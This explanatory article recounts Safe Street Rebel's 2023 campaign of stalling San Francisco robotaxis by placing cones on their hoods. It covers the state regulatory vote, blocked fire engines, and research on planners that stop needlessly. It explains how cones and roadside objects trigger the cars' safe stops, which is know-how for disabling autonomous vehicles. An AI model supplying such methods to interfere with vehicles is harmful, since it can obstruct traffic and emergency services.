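# Safe Street Rebel's "Week of Cone": the July 2023 protest against driverless taxis in San Francisco

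## Who was behind the Week of Cone, and what were they protesting against?

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stalled driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods, which it called "coning". A coned car stops and does not move until someone removes the cone. The group announced the campaign, the Week of Cone, on 5 July with a video inviting everyone in the city to join in. The activists were responding to a vote planned for 13 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission, a state regulator, was to decide whether two companies could charge for driverless rides across the whole city at any hour. The companies were Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The commission postponed the vote to 10 August and then approved both companies' requests.

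### The group

Safe Street Rebel began in 2021, when a circle of cyclists on Twitter organised against the mayor's decision to let cars back onto the Great Highway, an oceanfront road that San Francisco had closed to them during the pandemic, according to McFadden (2024), in *Safe Street Rebel*. The group has no leader, paid staff or official mission, and it is not a registered nonprofit. Members can start a campaign under its name and count on the others to publicise it. One organiser told McFadden that he sometimes learns of an action from the news and is glad he had no part in it, while another said that using the name takes some consensus. Anonymous members often explained the group's reasons to reporters in July 2023, but because the group is so loosely organised, those reasons were partly the members' own.

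Safe Street Rebel had staged other theatrical street protests before the cones. In its 2022 "Just A Minute" action, members blocked cars parked in the Valencia Street bike lanes. Their signs read "So sorry, just a minute", like the notes some drivers leave on their windshields. Members also made about two dozen signs for hard-to-spot bus stops, with routes, hours and the logo of Muni, the city's transit system. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the streets and Muni, later took down many of the signs without notice. Members told Mission Local (2023), a local news site whose reporter went out with four of them on the night of 8 July, that their relationship with the agency was "love-hate". They also said that quite a few of the group work in tech.

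One organiser told McFadden that Safe Street Rebel filled a gap left by Critical Mass and the Bike Coalition. The organiser said that Critical Mass, a radical bicycle protest that once blocked the city's streets, lost much of its following in 2012, and that the Bike Coalition, its more respectable counterpart, came to depend partly on city money, which makes disruptive protest against the city risky for it.

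### What Cruise and Waymo could already do

Both companies ran small fleets of robotaxis, taxis that drive themselves. Mission Local (2023) reported in August that Cruise had permits for 303 cars in San Francisco. Waymo had 250 active vehicles, with about 100 on the city's roads at any given time. Cruise said it had 100 cars out by day and 300 by night, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), a story from the broadcaster NPR. Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, cited a Bloomberg report that more than 80,000 people were on Waymo's waiting list.

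News accounts differed on what the vote would change. Vice's *‘Week of Cone’* first reported that it would authorise larger fleets, then issued a correction saying that the vote was about fares. The California Public Utilities Commission's own documents settle most of this. Its *Draft Resolution TL-19145* (2023) contains the terms for Cruise, and its *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), cited here in the version of 10 August, contains those for Waymo. A "safety driver" is an employee who sits in the car and can take over.

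| Company | Already allowed in San Francisco | What approval would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Paid driverless rides in part of the city, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.; free driverless rides citywide at any hour; paid rides with a safety driver citywide at any hour | Paid driverless rides citywide at any hour |
| Waymo | Free driverless rides citywide at any hour; paid rides with a safety driver citywide at any hour | Paid driverless rides citywide at any hour |

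Vice's correction is therefore fully accurate for Waymo, but for Cruise the vote also concerned the hours and area of its paid service. Both companies were already allowed to run empty cars or offer free rides in the daytime.

The commission had never capped the number of cars, and its staff declined to add a limit when the city asked for growth in fixed steps. The vote would therefore not lift a cap, although a Safe Street Rebel member said it would allow an "unlimited fleet size". The member's worry was still reasonable, because a company that can charge for every ride has more reason to run a large fleet. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said on 25 July that the city could absorb "several thousand" of the company's vehicles.

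The two items were on the consent agenda, which commissioners pass in a single vote unless one of them asks for discussion. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Public Agenda 3530* (2023), staff wrote that the safety effects of driverless passenger service, good and bad, were "uncertain at this time" and that they did not expect significant risks from either company's proposal.

### Why the state decided

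Two state agencies regulate paid robotaxi services under California law, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judges whether a driverless car can operate safely on public roads. The commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, its permission to carry passengers in driverless cars lapses automatically. Cities can enforce the traffic code and their own ordinances, but they do not license robotaxi services.

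The SFMTA and two other San Francisco city bodies filed protests against both applications, asking the commission to keep paid driverless service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. Commission staff ruled that these were not proper protests and treated them as comments. Under the commission's rules, a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. Los Angeles asked for local permitting power, but the commission refused to delegate its authority.

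The arrangement is still in place. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more parts of Northern and Southern California, with a vehicle the DMV had approved.

### Blocked buses and fire engines

Safe Street Rebel's most concrete complaint was that robotaxis got in the way. One member told Disconnect, a technology newsletter, that the cars blocked buses "basically every night". Taylor, citing Wired, gave a much lower count of 12 reported incidents involving the city's transport agency between September 2022 and March 2023, with a warning that the true figure could be much higher.

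The evidence on fire engines is better because firefighters wrote reports, 55 of which Mission Local (2023) published. On 22 January, a Cruise car kept advancing on a crew and its hoses until a firefighter smashed its window. On 7 June, a robotaxi blocked an engine inside its station, and Waymo's remote staff took more than eight minutes to have the car put into manual mode. The department had been filing such cases as "Unusual Occurrence" reports, but by June it had renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson acknowledged that month that nobody had yet been killed or injured as a result, according to *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Firehouse.

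Cruise replied that it kept communication open with first responders and used their feedback. Waymo said it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. In its slides for a hearing on 7 August, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the City and County of San Francisco objected that the training did not address current problems and that the cars and the companies' remote staff needed better training instead.

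Several totals circulated that summer, and reporters and activists sometimes gave the wrong period for them. The last major set comes from a 17 August letter by the City and County of San Francisco (2023) updating federal regulators on Cruise.

| Count | Source | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Fire department, in Firehouse | 1 January to June 2023 | Robotaxi incident reports |
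| 66 | Fire chief, in Taylor | May 2022 to early July 2023 | Incidents the department had logged |
| About 50 | City and County of San Francisco, slides | 2023, up to 7 August | Written fire department reports |
| 55 | Fire department, in Mission Local | "The past year and change", up to August 2023 | Written fire department reports |
| More than 43 | City and County of San Francisco, letter | Up to 16 August 2023 | Written fire department reports on Cruise alone |
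| Almost 600 | City and County of San Francisco, slides | From the start of driverless service to August 2023 | Incidents of all kinds reported to the city |

The figures of 39 and 50 are consistent with a single tally that grew through 2023. The figure of 66 covers a longer period. A Safe Street Rebel member told Disconnect that it was the total for the year to date, but this was almost certainly a mistake, since the department had only about 50 written reports for 2023 a month later. NPR said the 55 incidents occurred within six months, but that period is also too short, because the examples Mission Local printed go back to January.

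It is unclear why the chief's figure of 66 in July is higher than the 55 written reports in August, since both seem to cover a similar period. One guess is that the 66 included incidents nobody wrote up.

All of these figures are probably too low. The companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so the city relied on people choosing to report incidents. The commission then discounted the city's reports on Waymo as "anecdotes" that did not justify changing its findings, and promised to collect better data through a separate process. It was right that the evidence was weak, but the city could not produce better evidence while the companies kept their records private.

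### The safety record

Both companies answered their critics chiefly with crash figures. They told NPR that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without a human death or life-threatening injury. Commission staff largely accepted this, noting five collisions under Cruise's driverless permit since June 2022, none of which caused injuries, and no injury collisions for driverless Waymo cars in California.

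San Francisco contested the Waymo finding with an analysis suggesting that Waymo's injury crash rate was higher than that of average human drivers. The commission found the analysis not rigorous enough and pointed out that the four injury collisions at issue had all happened with a safety driver on board. By 17 August the city was arguing more modestly, in a letter, that driverless cars in general had driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison with people. The letter also praised Cruise's cars for apparently keeping to speed limits.

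Later evidence has favoured Waymo. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found that the driverless cars had markedly fewer injury crashes. However, the study was Waymo's own, and crash rates don't include other problems, such as a car stopped in front of a fire station.

Safe Street Rebel's video also cited a crash in which a Waymo car killed a dog. According to Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* (2023), a safety driver was present, so the crash is weak evidence about cars without one.

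### Cameras, consent and more cars

The group also called robotaxis "a surveillance nightmare" in its announcement. The cars film the streets they drive on, and police had begun to use the footage in investigations, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Self-Driving Cars Disrupt Emergency Services and Raise Privacy Concerns in San Francisco* (2023). In its statements to Vice and Fortune that July, Cruise discussed traffic, safety and its services, including free rides for late-night workers and two million meals delivered to people short of food, but did not mention cameras.

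Members of the group also objected that residents had not consented to the cars. One told Vice that San Franciscans had never agreed to be "unpaid human guinea pigs" for private companies, and another complained to Disconnect that nobody elects the commissioners who had the final say. One of the commissioners, John Reynolds, had been Cruise's managing counsel until 2021 and did not recuse himself. City politicians made much the same case, and Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, also used the guinea-pig comparison. Residents' own views are less clear. The member who spoke to Disconnect said most of them disliked the cars, but cited no survey. Waymo's long waiting list shows interest in riding, but not how the rest of the city felt. The commission had also received 38 letters supporting Waymo and 39 supporting Cruise, several of them from organisations of blind and disabled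 people who hoped for easier travel.

The same member compared robotaxis with Uber and Lyft. A decade earlier, the activist said, regulators had believed those companies' promises of less congestion, lower emissions and fewer privately owned cars. The activist cited a 2020 report by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority as finding that the two services had caused most of the city's new congestion and had increased emissions. This is only an analogy, but it bears directly on the commission's reasoning, because lower emissions were among the official goals of its robotaxi programme, and it proposed to approve the wider service first and monitor progress towards those goals afterwards.

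The activists' more basic objection was to cars themselves, however safe. "Whoever or whatever is driving," a member told Vice, "a car is still a car." They argued that even a flawless robotaxi would take up road space and draw riders and money away from public transport. They also feared that lawmakers would eventually rewrite street rules to suit robotaxis at the expense of pedestrians. They wanted fewer cars of every kind, more protected bike lanes, more streets closed to traffic and free public transport.

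## How did a traffic cone stop a driverless car, and how was it done on the street?

### The discovery

A member of Safe Street Rebel told Disconnect that a couple of them were at Critical Mass, the bicycle protest, when they saw a robotaxi with a cone on it and realised that the cone had disabled the car. The group had wanted to protest against driverless cars for a while. Cones suited the purpose because anyone in the city could find one and the result looked striking.

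A member gave Vice a slightly different account, in which a few of them were out walking one night when they saw the cone. They could not tell whether it had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a car that had already broken down. The two accounts may describe the same evening, or different members of a loose group may have seen different cars. Neither member said who had placed the cone.

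If the car had already failed, the sighting was not evidence that cones stop cars. The group got its evidence later, when members put cones on working robotaxis and the cars stopped.

### What the cars did

Several reporters watched it happen. AFP's *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety* (2023) describes a robotaxi slowing down on a dark street and masked figures surrounding it. One of them sets a cone on the hood, the hazard lights come on, and the car stops in the middle of the road. Kerr's radio report for NPR, *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, describes two activists running out to an empty Waymo at a busy intersection. Its side lights begin to flash and it stays put. The local news site SFist (2023) doubted the group's first posts but accepted that the trick worked after seeing footage from the television station KPIX.

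Sources differ on what it took to get a car moving again. KQED reported that a coned car would stay put until someone removed the cone, which any passer-by could have done. KPIX's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) reported that the cars were stuck until a technician arrived to reset them, which would mean that only the company could free them. The activists told Mission Local that company teams could arrive within ten minutes, though that seems to have been a fast response rather than a typical one.

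### Why a cone worked

A member told Vice that the group guessed the cone partly blocked the car's lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. A human driver could not drive safely with a cone on the hood either, but could get out and remove it. Hackaday (2023), a website for hardware hobbyists, gave much the same explanation and added that the cone obstructed the cameras. This is plausible, though a cone on the hood hides only part of the view, and robotaxis carry lidar on the body as well as the roof.

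Another explanation, which Mission Local gave without a source, is that the cars treat cones as sure signs of an emergency. Road crews use cones to close lanes, so it makes sense for the software to avoid them. A cone on the hood also stays in front of the car whichever way it steers, so the software would be unable to find a route around it.

Another possibility is that the cone itself did not matter. Any unexplained object on the hood might trigger the safe stop, a fallback in which a driverless car that cannot safely continue halts and waits for help. The activists' complaints support this. The member who spoke to Disconnect said that robotaxis often failed without any cone, and then turned on their hazard lights and sat there until a technician came. Coned cars did the same, which is probably why the members who talked to Vice could not tell whether their first coned car had already broken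 down.

The safe stop is the most likely explanation, partly because it is compatible with the other two. A blocked sensor or a cone in an impossible place could have triggered it. The activists used cones for their protest, but trying other objects would have helped to settle the matter, since a cardboard box on the hood would block the sensors without looking like a sign of roadworks.

Neither Waymo nor Cruise responded when NPR asked why the cones worked. Waymo told Mission Local that the activists' "understanding of how AVs operate" was incorrect, but did not correct it. Waymo may have meant that the group was wrong about why the cones worked. If it meant that cones did not stop its cars, Kerr's report contradicts it.

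Readers of *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, disagreed in the comments about whether the behaviour was a fault. One commenter, signing as Brad Templeton, called the stop a feature because the cars were meant to be extremely cautious in their early years and would come to tolerate strange things better. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, replied that the real weakness was that the car could not remove the cone. More tolerance would not help, he argued, because driving off with a loose cone on the hood would be dangerous. Robinson's argument is stronger on this point. A company could teach its cars to ignore many harmless objects, but a loose cone might fly off into traffic.

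### Research on overcautious software

Ziwen Wan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, worked with Shen and other colleagues to find ordinary objects that make a driverless car stop or give up a manoeuvre unnecessarily (*Too Afraid to Drive*, 2022). They studied the planner, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes once the sensors have identified what is around the car. They expected companies to make planners as cautious as possible, because a single fatal crash can bring lawsuits and halt a whole business.

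The researchers first defined needless stops using rules based on normal driving. For example, a car following its lane should keep going if every stationary object nearby is outside the lane. Their program, PlanFuzz, then searched for such stops by placing boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other vehicles around a simulated car without breaking those rules. It repeatedly changed the arrangement, keeping the versions that came closest to causing a wrong decision.

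The team ran PlanFuzz on three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, with 11,912 starting cases across eight driving situations. They found nine flaws, at least one in each planner. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could make it abandon a lane change it needed to reach its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. The researchers judged that only one of the nine was likely to be a programming mistake; the other eight came from overcautious settings or logic.

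One of the flaws in Apollo comes down to simple arithmetic. The software kept a margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object, even one outside the lane. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box just beyond each edge, the space it counted as usable was:

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default car was 2.11 metres wide, so the software treated an empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car would stop and stay there.

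Autoware had a similar flaw, with even larger margins. When the researchers put two cardboard boxes beside a simulated road, the car stopped about ten metres short of them and had not moved half an hour later. They also drove a real car manually along a marked lane in a parking lot, past a box and a trash can, and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware. The software output a decision to stop for every frame.

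Wan and colleagues did not think such flaws would be easy to fix. Smaller margins would mean fewer pointless stops but might make the car less safe. They raised the possibility of varying the margin with speed, since a slow car needs less room, but left the design of such a system to later work.

The researchers did not test Cruise's or Waymo's software, so their results cannot show why a cone stopped those cars. They also left out objects placed directly in front of the car, because they did not consider stopping for them a flaw. A cone on the hood is much closer to that case than to a box beside the road. The research does support the general point Wan made to NPR that designers make the software conservative because a safety failure would be so serious, and that as a result a car sometimes fails to drive normally when it is safe to do so.

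The paper does describe one incident with a Waymo, in which a passenger's video showed the car stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that were not blocking its road. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner rather than the sensors, but they could not confirm it.

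### The night of 8 July

On the street, coning was mostly waiting. On the fourth night of the campaign, a Mission Local reporter joined four members, who met in Duboce Park at about 9:30 p.m. with traffic cones in the front baskets of their bicycles. The cones carried the name of PG&E, the local power company, and had come from the Sunset District, in the west of the city.

The park is on the Wiggle, a flat, zigzagging route that cyclists use to cross the Haight without climbing hills. The riders stood beside the road and watched for robotaxis. After several nights of practice, they could pick one out from 60 feet away. The first one they spotted, shortly before 10 p.m., was too far away to reach. They then stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street. They also tried to cone a Waymo that turned out to have a passenger in it.

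At 10:40 p.m. the four protesters stopped their last car, a Cruise at Fell and Baker streets, while an older pedestrian cheered them on. They went home at 11, having stopped three cars in an hour and a half. They had seen about eight robotaxis in 45 minutes on the Wiggle, which annoyed them because they considered it the city's best bike route and could not see why the cars had to use it.

The method had hardly changed by August, when an NPR reporter went along. The activists, who had e-bikes and masks, waited at a corner until a robotaxi appeared. Two of them ran out with a cone, checked that the car was empty, put the cone on its hood and rode away.

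### How many cars the group stopped

There is no exact count of the cars stopped. The group told Mission Local that it stopped about ten vehicles on the best night of the first week. Each Cruise had its own name, and members sometimes recognised one they had stopped before, so there were more stops over the week than different cars.

News reports gave only rough totals. AFP wrote on 16 July that activists had stopped cars with cones "dozens of times" in the past week, and KPIX reported on 25 July that they had stopped dozens of cars in two weeks. In August, KQED reported dozens over the past few months. These totals are compatible if most of the coning happened in July, but none of the three outlets explained how it got its figure.

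The conings had little effect on the companies. Ten cars would be about one in forty of those the two companies had out at night, and Taylor cited a figure of 1,000 Cruise trips a day. These figures support Cruise's statement to Vice that the conings had no significant impact on its service.

### Coning by other people

Some people outside the group may have taken up its invitation to join in. UnderscoreSF, a local website, reproduced a 6 July post in which the group called the first night a hit and asked followers to "keep sending in your coning submissions", which implies that some had already arrived. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Robotaxi Haters In San Francisco Are Disabling the AVs With Traffic Cones*, also reported that people were apparently sending them in, but could not establish how many. The group had no formal membership, so it is hard to say who counted as an outsider.

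Vice reported that in 2025, Santa Monica residents who had lost sleep to the beeping and honking of Waymos near a charging site began putting cones on the cars' hoods, inspired by Safe Street Rebel. During the same dispute, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press, someone left cones in the alleys leading to Waymo's lots, where they confused the cars and made them stop.

### Whether it still works

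Nobody appears to have published a test of how Waymo's current cars respond to a cone on the hood. The closest recent evidence comes from Denver, where a man trapped Waymos and threw eggs at them in autumn 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, wrote that the man stopped a Waymo by pulling his own car in front of it, then used cones to hold it there, because Waymo programs its cars to treat cones as marking areas they must not enter. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he placed the cones around the vehicles. Waymo counted at least 30 egg attacks, but the police report covers only seven.

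The Denver incidents suggest that a Waymo in 2026 still would not push past cones in its way, and neither would a careful human driver, at least until someone moved them. Waymo has also had the opposite problem with roadworks. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

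## How did the videos spread, and did the attention change the state's decision?

### The video

In Safe Street Rebel's 73-second video of 5 July, the activists argue against robotaxis before explaining what to do about them. The video opens with the line "So, what's the deal with the self-driving cars all over SF", according to UnderscoreSF (2023). The activists repeat the companies' promise to reduce traffic and collisions, and clips show robotaxis getting in construction workers' way, stalling at crosswalks and nearly hitting city buses. They then bring up deaths, the companies' cooperation with the police, and robotaxis' need for streets designed around cars. They finish by arguing that robotaxis exist to keep car companies dominant and make it harder for public transport to survive.

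The weakest claim is that robotaxis had "un-alived a person and a dog". TikTok users adopted the euphemism "un-alived" because they believed the app suppressed videos with words like "killed". A robotaxi had killed a dog, but neither company had reported a human death. The activists probably meant the Uber test car that, as KQED noted, killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver on board. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, called the script "a bit hyperbolic" but found "nuggets of truth" in it.

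The group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood. Taylor quoted the group as adding, "It's really fun and anyone can do it." Government Technology's *Why are people putting traffic cones on self-driving cars in San Francisco?* quoted another line, "tell these companies what you think with a cone".

Safe Street Rebel's announcement, *Welcome to Week of Cone*, gave people two ways to fight back. "The Fun Way" was coning. "The Responsible Way" was to tune in to the commission's meeting at 11 a.m. on 13 July and give public comment, and the announcement linked to the details. A member told Disconnect that most people did not know the vote was happening, so publicising it was one of the campaign's main aims.

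### How it spread

The group posted the video on TikTok and Twitter, and changed its Twitter display name to "ConeSF – Week of Cone" for the campaign. On 6 July David Zipper, a transport writer and visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, reposted the video. UnderscoreSF reported that he then defended the protest, writing that regulators were forcing San Franciscans to be guinea pigs for unfinished technology and that "active protest is a reasonable response".

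Mission Local reported that one of the tweets had about 4.6 million views within days, but did not say which one. Soon afterwards, TechSpot (2023) reported almost 5 million Twitter views for the video. Either number could be for the group's own tweet or for Zipper's. Twitter counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people may have watched to the end, and many of them did not live in San Francisco.

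By 10 July the video had disappeared from TikTok. Taylor asked the company why and got no answer, and neither Taylor nor Disconnect found out who had taken it down. The removal probably made little difference, because copies stayed up on Twitter and Instagram, and news sites were already embedding them.

By 8 July, when a Mission Local reporter joined its members, the group had received requests from about 35 media outlets, and members were taking turns giving interviews. They had refused Fox News twice, but the group was loosely organized, and a member calling themself "Cone" appeared in *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods*, a report by Fox 11, a local Fox television station.

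### What the press called it

TechCrunch and The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* covered the protest in its first week. Taylor's story for Fortune followed on 10 July. The Guardian, Vice and the local station ABC7 all interviewed members, and Futurism's *Annoyed Residents Disabling Self-Driving Cars by Placing Traffic Cones on Their Hoods* drew on the last two. Local television was still reporting on the cones in late July, and NPR's story came out in late August, after the vote. The outlets described the same act in quite different terms:

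| Outlet | Date in 2023 | Description of the protest |
|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch, in Slashdot | Before 10 July | A "now-viral prank" and a form of protest |
| The Drive | Before 10 July | Sabotage by "grumpy locals" |
| Taylor, for Fortune | 10 July | Sabotage, and a "viral prank" |
| Vice | Before 13 July | A revival of century-old protests against cars, and not a prank |
| Futurism | Before 13 July | A "pitched battle", but also "prankish" |
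| KPIX | 25 July | An "all-out war" |
| KQED, from NPR | Late August | Street theatre, in a local tradition of protest against technology companies |

Waymo called the protest vandalism. Cruise told Fox 11 that the videos came from a local group that opposed cars generally. That was true, but it gave viewers a reason to discount what the group said about robotaxis. The Drive advised readers to take the group's claims "with a grain of salt" because the activists thought all cars were bad.

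"Prank" fits the tone, since the group itself called coning fun, but not the purpose. "Sabotage" suggests lasting damage, whereas a coned car could drive again once someone had dealt with the cone. Vice's reporter compared the protest to the broad campaign against cars in early twentieth-century American cities, which the historian Peter Norton describes in *Fighting Traffic*, and to the protests that stopped urban motorways in the 1960s. This comparison suits a group that wanted fewer cars of any kind. NPR compared the protesters to the San Franciscans who blocked Google's commuter buses and threw rental scooters into the bay, which suits the complaint that companies were testing products on a city without asking. Members of Safe Street Rebel made both arguments, so both comparisons fit.

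Nearly all these outlets told readers about the coming vote, as the organisers wanted, whatever they called the protest. But several reports were vague or wrong about what the commission was deciding.

### Why the image worked

Members thought the video spread beyond people who agreed with them because of the joke. "Even if you support these vehicles, it's really funny," one told Mission Local. A cone on the hood looks like a horn, and investors call a start-up worth more than a billion dollars a "unicorn", so the activists said they had taken a tech company and "made it a unicorn". An organiser told NPR it was funny that a common traffic cone had defeated billions of dollars of investment.

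The member who spoke to Disconnect also gave a political explanation, saying that people everywhere, with or without robotaxis, were tired of seeing their cities go out of their way to accommodate technology companies. This is harder to establish, since a person can share a funny video without accepting its argument. Some viewers rejected it. The Drive quoted a Twitter user who saw a "strange, anti-progress agenda", and a Slashdot commenter asked whether the group was protesting against malfunctions by creating more of them. Under Mission Local's story, some commenters who said they cycled nearly every day called robotaxis safer than human drivers and the protest pointless. Online commenters are not a fair sample of the city, but the group might have expected regular cyclists to support it.

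### The postponement

On the afternoon of Monday 10 July, three days before the meeting, the commission put the vote off until 10 August. Safe Street Rebel called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working".

The commission told ABC7 that a commissioner had requested the postponement but gave no details, Curry (2023) reported in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco*. In the commission's *Public Agenda 3531* (2023), for the August meeting, staff listed the earlier dates for both companies' items with commissioner Genevieve Shiroma's name beside each, apparently to show who had held the items back, but they gave no reason either.

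The best evidence against the group's claim is that the commission had already postponed the vote once, from 29 June to 13 July, before the Week of Cone began. It announced that delay only a day ahead, citing "further review", according to Tech Brew (2023). The California Public Utilities Commission's July agenda lists Shiroma's name beside the June date, so it seems that the same commissioner held the items back both times.

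By then, city officials and the emergency services had been pressing the commission for weeks. San Francisco's transport officials wrote on 31 May that robotaxis were "not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment", and on 22 June the president of the police officers' union warned of dire consequences if the companies expanded. Transport Topics (2023) attributed both postponements to this growing resistance. CBS News' *Vote postponed on robotaxi expansion amid first responder backlash* linked the June delay to the fire department, whose assistant deputy chief, Darius Luttropp, said the cars were still "in school". The city's fire and police chiefs had also publicly opposed the expansion.

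Outsiders did not know what Shiroma wanted. *CPUC delays decision on robotaxis in SF; drivers ask for loan repayment* (2023), from the local news site 48 Hills, suggested that she might need more time to read the letters and comments, many of them hostile. Pete Bigelow of Automotive News suspected that the companies had not supplied enough data. At a commission meeting in June, representatives of Cruise and Waymo could not provide figures on how often their cars stopped because they could not continue. The Cruise manager said that some of these stops were "a nothing burger", while Waymo's representative said the company had no data in the form proposed and would have to develop it.

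Shiroma's next steps fit Bigelow's guess. In late July she ordered Cruise and Waymo to answer questions about their cars blocking traffic and emergency vehicles (Yuan, 2023, *Cruise, Waymo asked by California regulator to answer questions on traffic blocking*). Firefighters and transport officials had been documenting this problem for months. She also called a public conference for 7 August, where organisers asked members of the public to keep to the listed questions, according to the commission's transcript, *Status Conference* (2023).

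Coning therefore probably did not cause the delay. It may have helped a little, since a commissioner who already wanted more time may find it easier to ask while the story is in the national news. That effect would be very hard to isolate because the activists were repeating the officials' own complaints about blocked buses and fire engines. Shiroma did not credit coning in any known statement from that summer.

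The companies were unhappy with the delay. Waymo told ABC7 that every day without its permit had "critical impacts on road safety". Cruise said its cars had a strong safety record and that the state should help the technology grow quickly and safely.

### The vote

The commission approved both requests on 10 August, after more than six hours of public comment, according to Consumer Watchdog (2023), an advocacy group that opposed the expansion. The vote was 3–1, with Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds in favour and Shiroma against (Mission Local, 2023). The fifth commissioner, Karen Douglas, was absent.

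The long public comment session was the kind of participation that "The Responsible Way" had asked for, but taxi drivers, unions, disability groups and the companies' supporters had their own reasons to attend. Nobody seems to have counted how many speakers came because of the cone protest.

The CPUC (2023) did not mention the protest in its press release. It quoted John Reynolds, the former Cruise lawyer, who conceded that "we do not yet have the data" to judge robotaxis against human drivers but believed they could make roads safer. Alice Reynolds, the commission's president, said the resolutions met the commission's requirements. Staff had recommended approval in drafts published in May, and the commission granted what both companies had asked for. Even UnderscoreSF, which was delighted by the protest, had predicted it would not change the commissioners' minds.

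The postponement delayed paid driverless rides at all hours by four weeks and gave Shiroma time to question the companies in public. That questioning was the most opponents gained from the delay, and they failed to stop the expansion. Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the result "a huge milestone" for the industry.

San Francisco's government continued to oppose the approvals, and on 16 August it asked the commission to suspend both while it sought a rehearing (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). It argued that the city would "suffer serious harm", as quoted in *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), an account of the decision by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

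### After the vote

Safe Street Rebel also kept protesting. In July, a spokesperson calling himself John told KPIX that the protest would continue until there was "more accountability", and members were still going out at night with cones when NPR's story appeared in late August. By then, the DMV had made Cruise halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

Cruise's decline came from its own crashes and finances. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Fortune (2024) wrongly credited a city official with the suspension. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

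Waymo kept growing, and the size of its June 2026 recall implies a national fleet of nearly 4,000 cars or more.

After power cuts that began on 20 December 2025, the commission returned to the question Shiroma had put to the companies in July 2023. It asked robotaxi operators and others how stalled cars had affected the police, the fire service and other first responders, according to a filing by the SFMTA (2026).

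## Was coning harmless, and was it legal?

Safe Street Rebel told KPIX that it coned only empty cars so that nobody would be harmed or inconvenienced, while Waymo called coning vandalism. They were partly arguing about different things, since a cone can delay the traffic behind a car without damaging the car, and an act can be illegal even if it hurts nobody.

### Damage to the cars

The group asked people to place the cone gently, and anyone could lift it off. No known account from 2023 mentions a dent, a scratch or a repair bill. The companies had good reason to publicise damage, but Waymo complained to Mission Local of "unsafe and disrespectful behavior on our roadways", and Cruise complained of traffic congestion. Their silence about damage is fairly good evidence that the cones did little or none, although a company might touch up a scratched hood without announcing it.

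Coning took up some of the companies' staff time, since they sent people out to rescue the cars. Some of the empty cars may also have been on their way to a customer.

By 2024 the members' promise was looser. They aimed to provoke and upset people, they told McFadden, but not to do "massive property damage".

Other people have done far worse to robotaxis. A crowd burned a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024. Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* called this "a bit of overkill" when a cone would have stopped the car. People protesting immigration raids burned more Waymos in Los Angeles in June 2025, though Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether they had singled out the cars.

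### The group's rules

Members described their rules to reporters at least three times, and the rules changed a little each time.

| Account | Passengers | Streets | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Local, July 2023 | Try not to interfere with cars carrying people | No bus stops, and no cars in the middle of an intersection | No cones that are marking hazards |
| Kerr, August 2023 | No cars carrying people | No bus routes, but any other busy street is allowed | None mentioned |
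| McFadden, July 2024 | No cars with people inside | No bus routes | Nobody involved should be in physical danger |

The rule about passengers hardly changed. McFadden said it was meant to lower the risk of people in the car getting angry, so it protected the activists as well as the riders. The rule about buses became stricter, expanding from bus stops to bus routes. Its purpose was to keep buses from having to steer around a stalled car. The rule about intersections appears only in the first account.

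None of the three versions dealt with fire engines, which may need any street at any time. This gap matters because blocking fire engines was among the best-documented complaints against robotaxis.

People also had to know the rules to follow them. The July video invited the whole city to take part, but its instructions, as news outlets reported them, did not mention bus stops or intersections.

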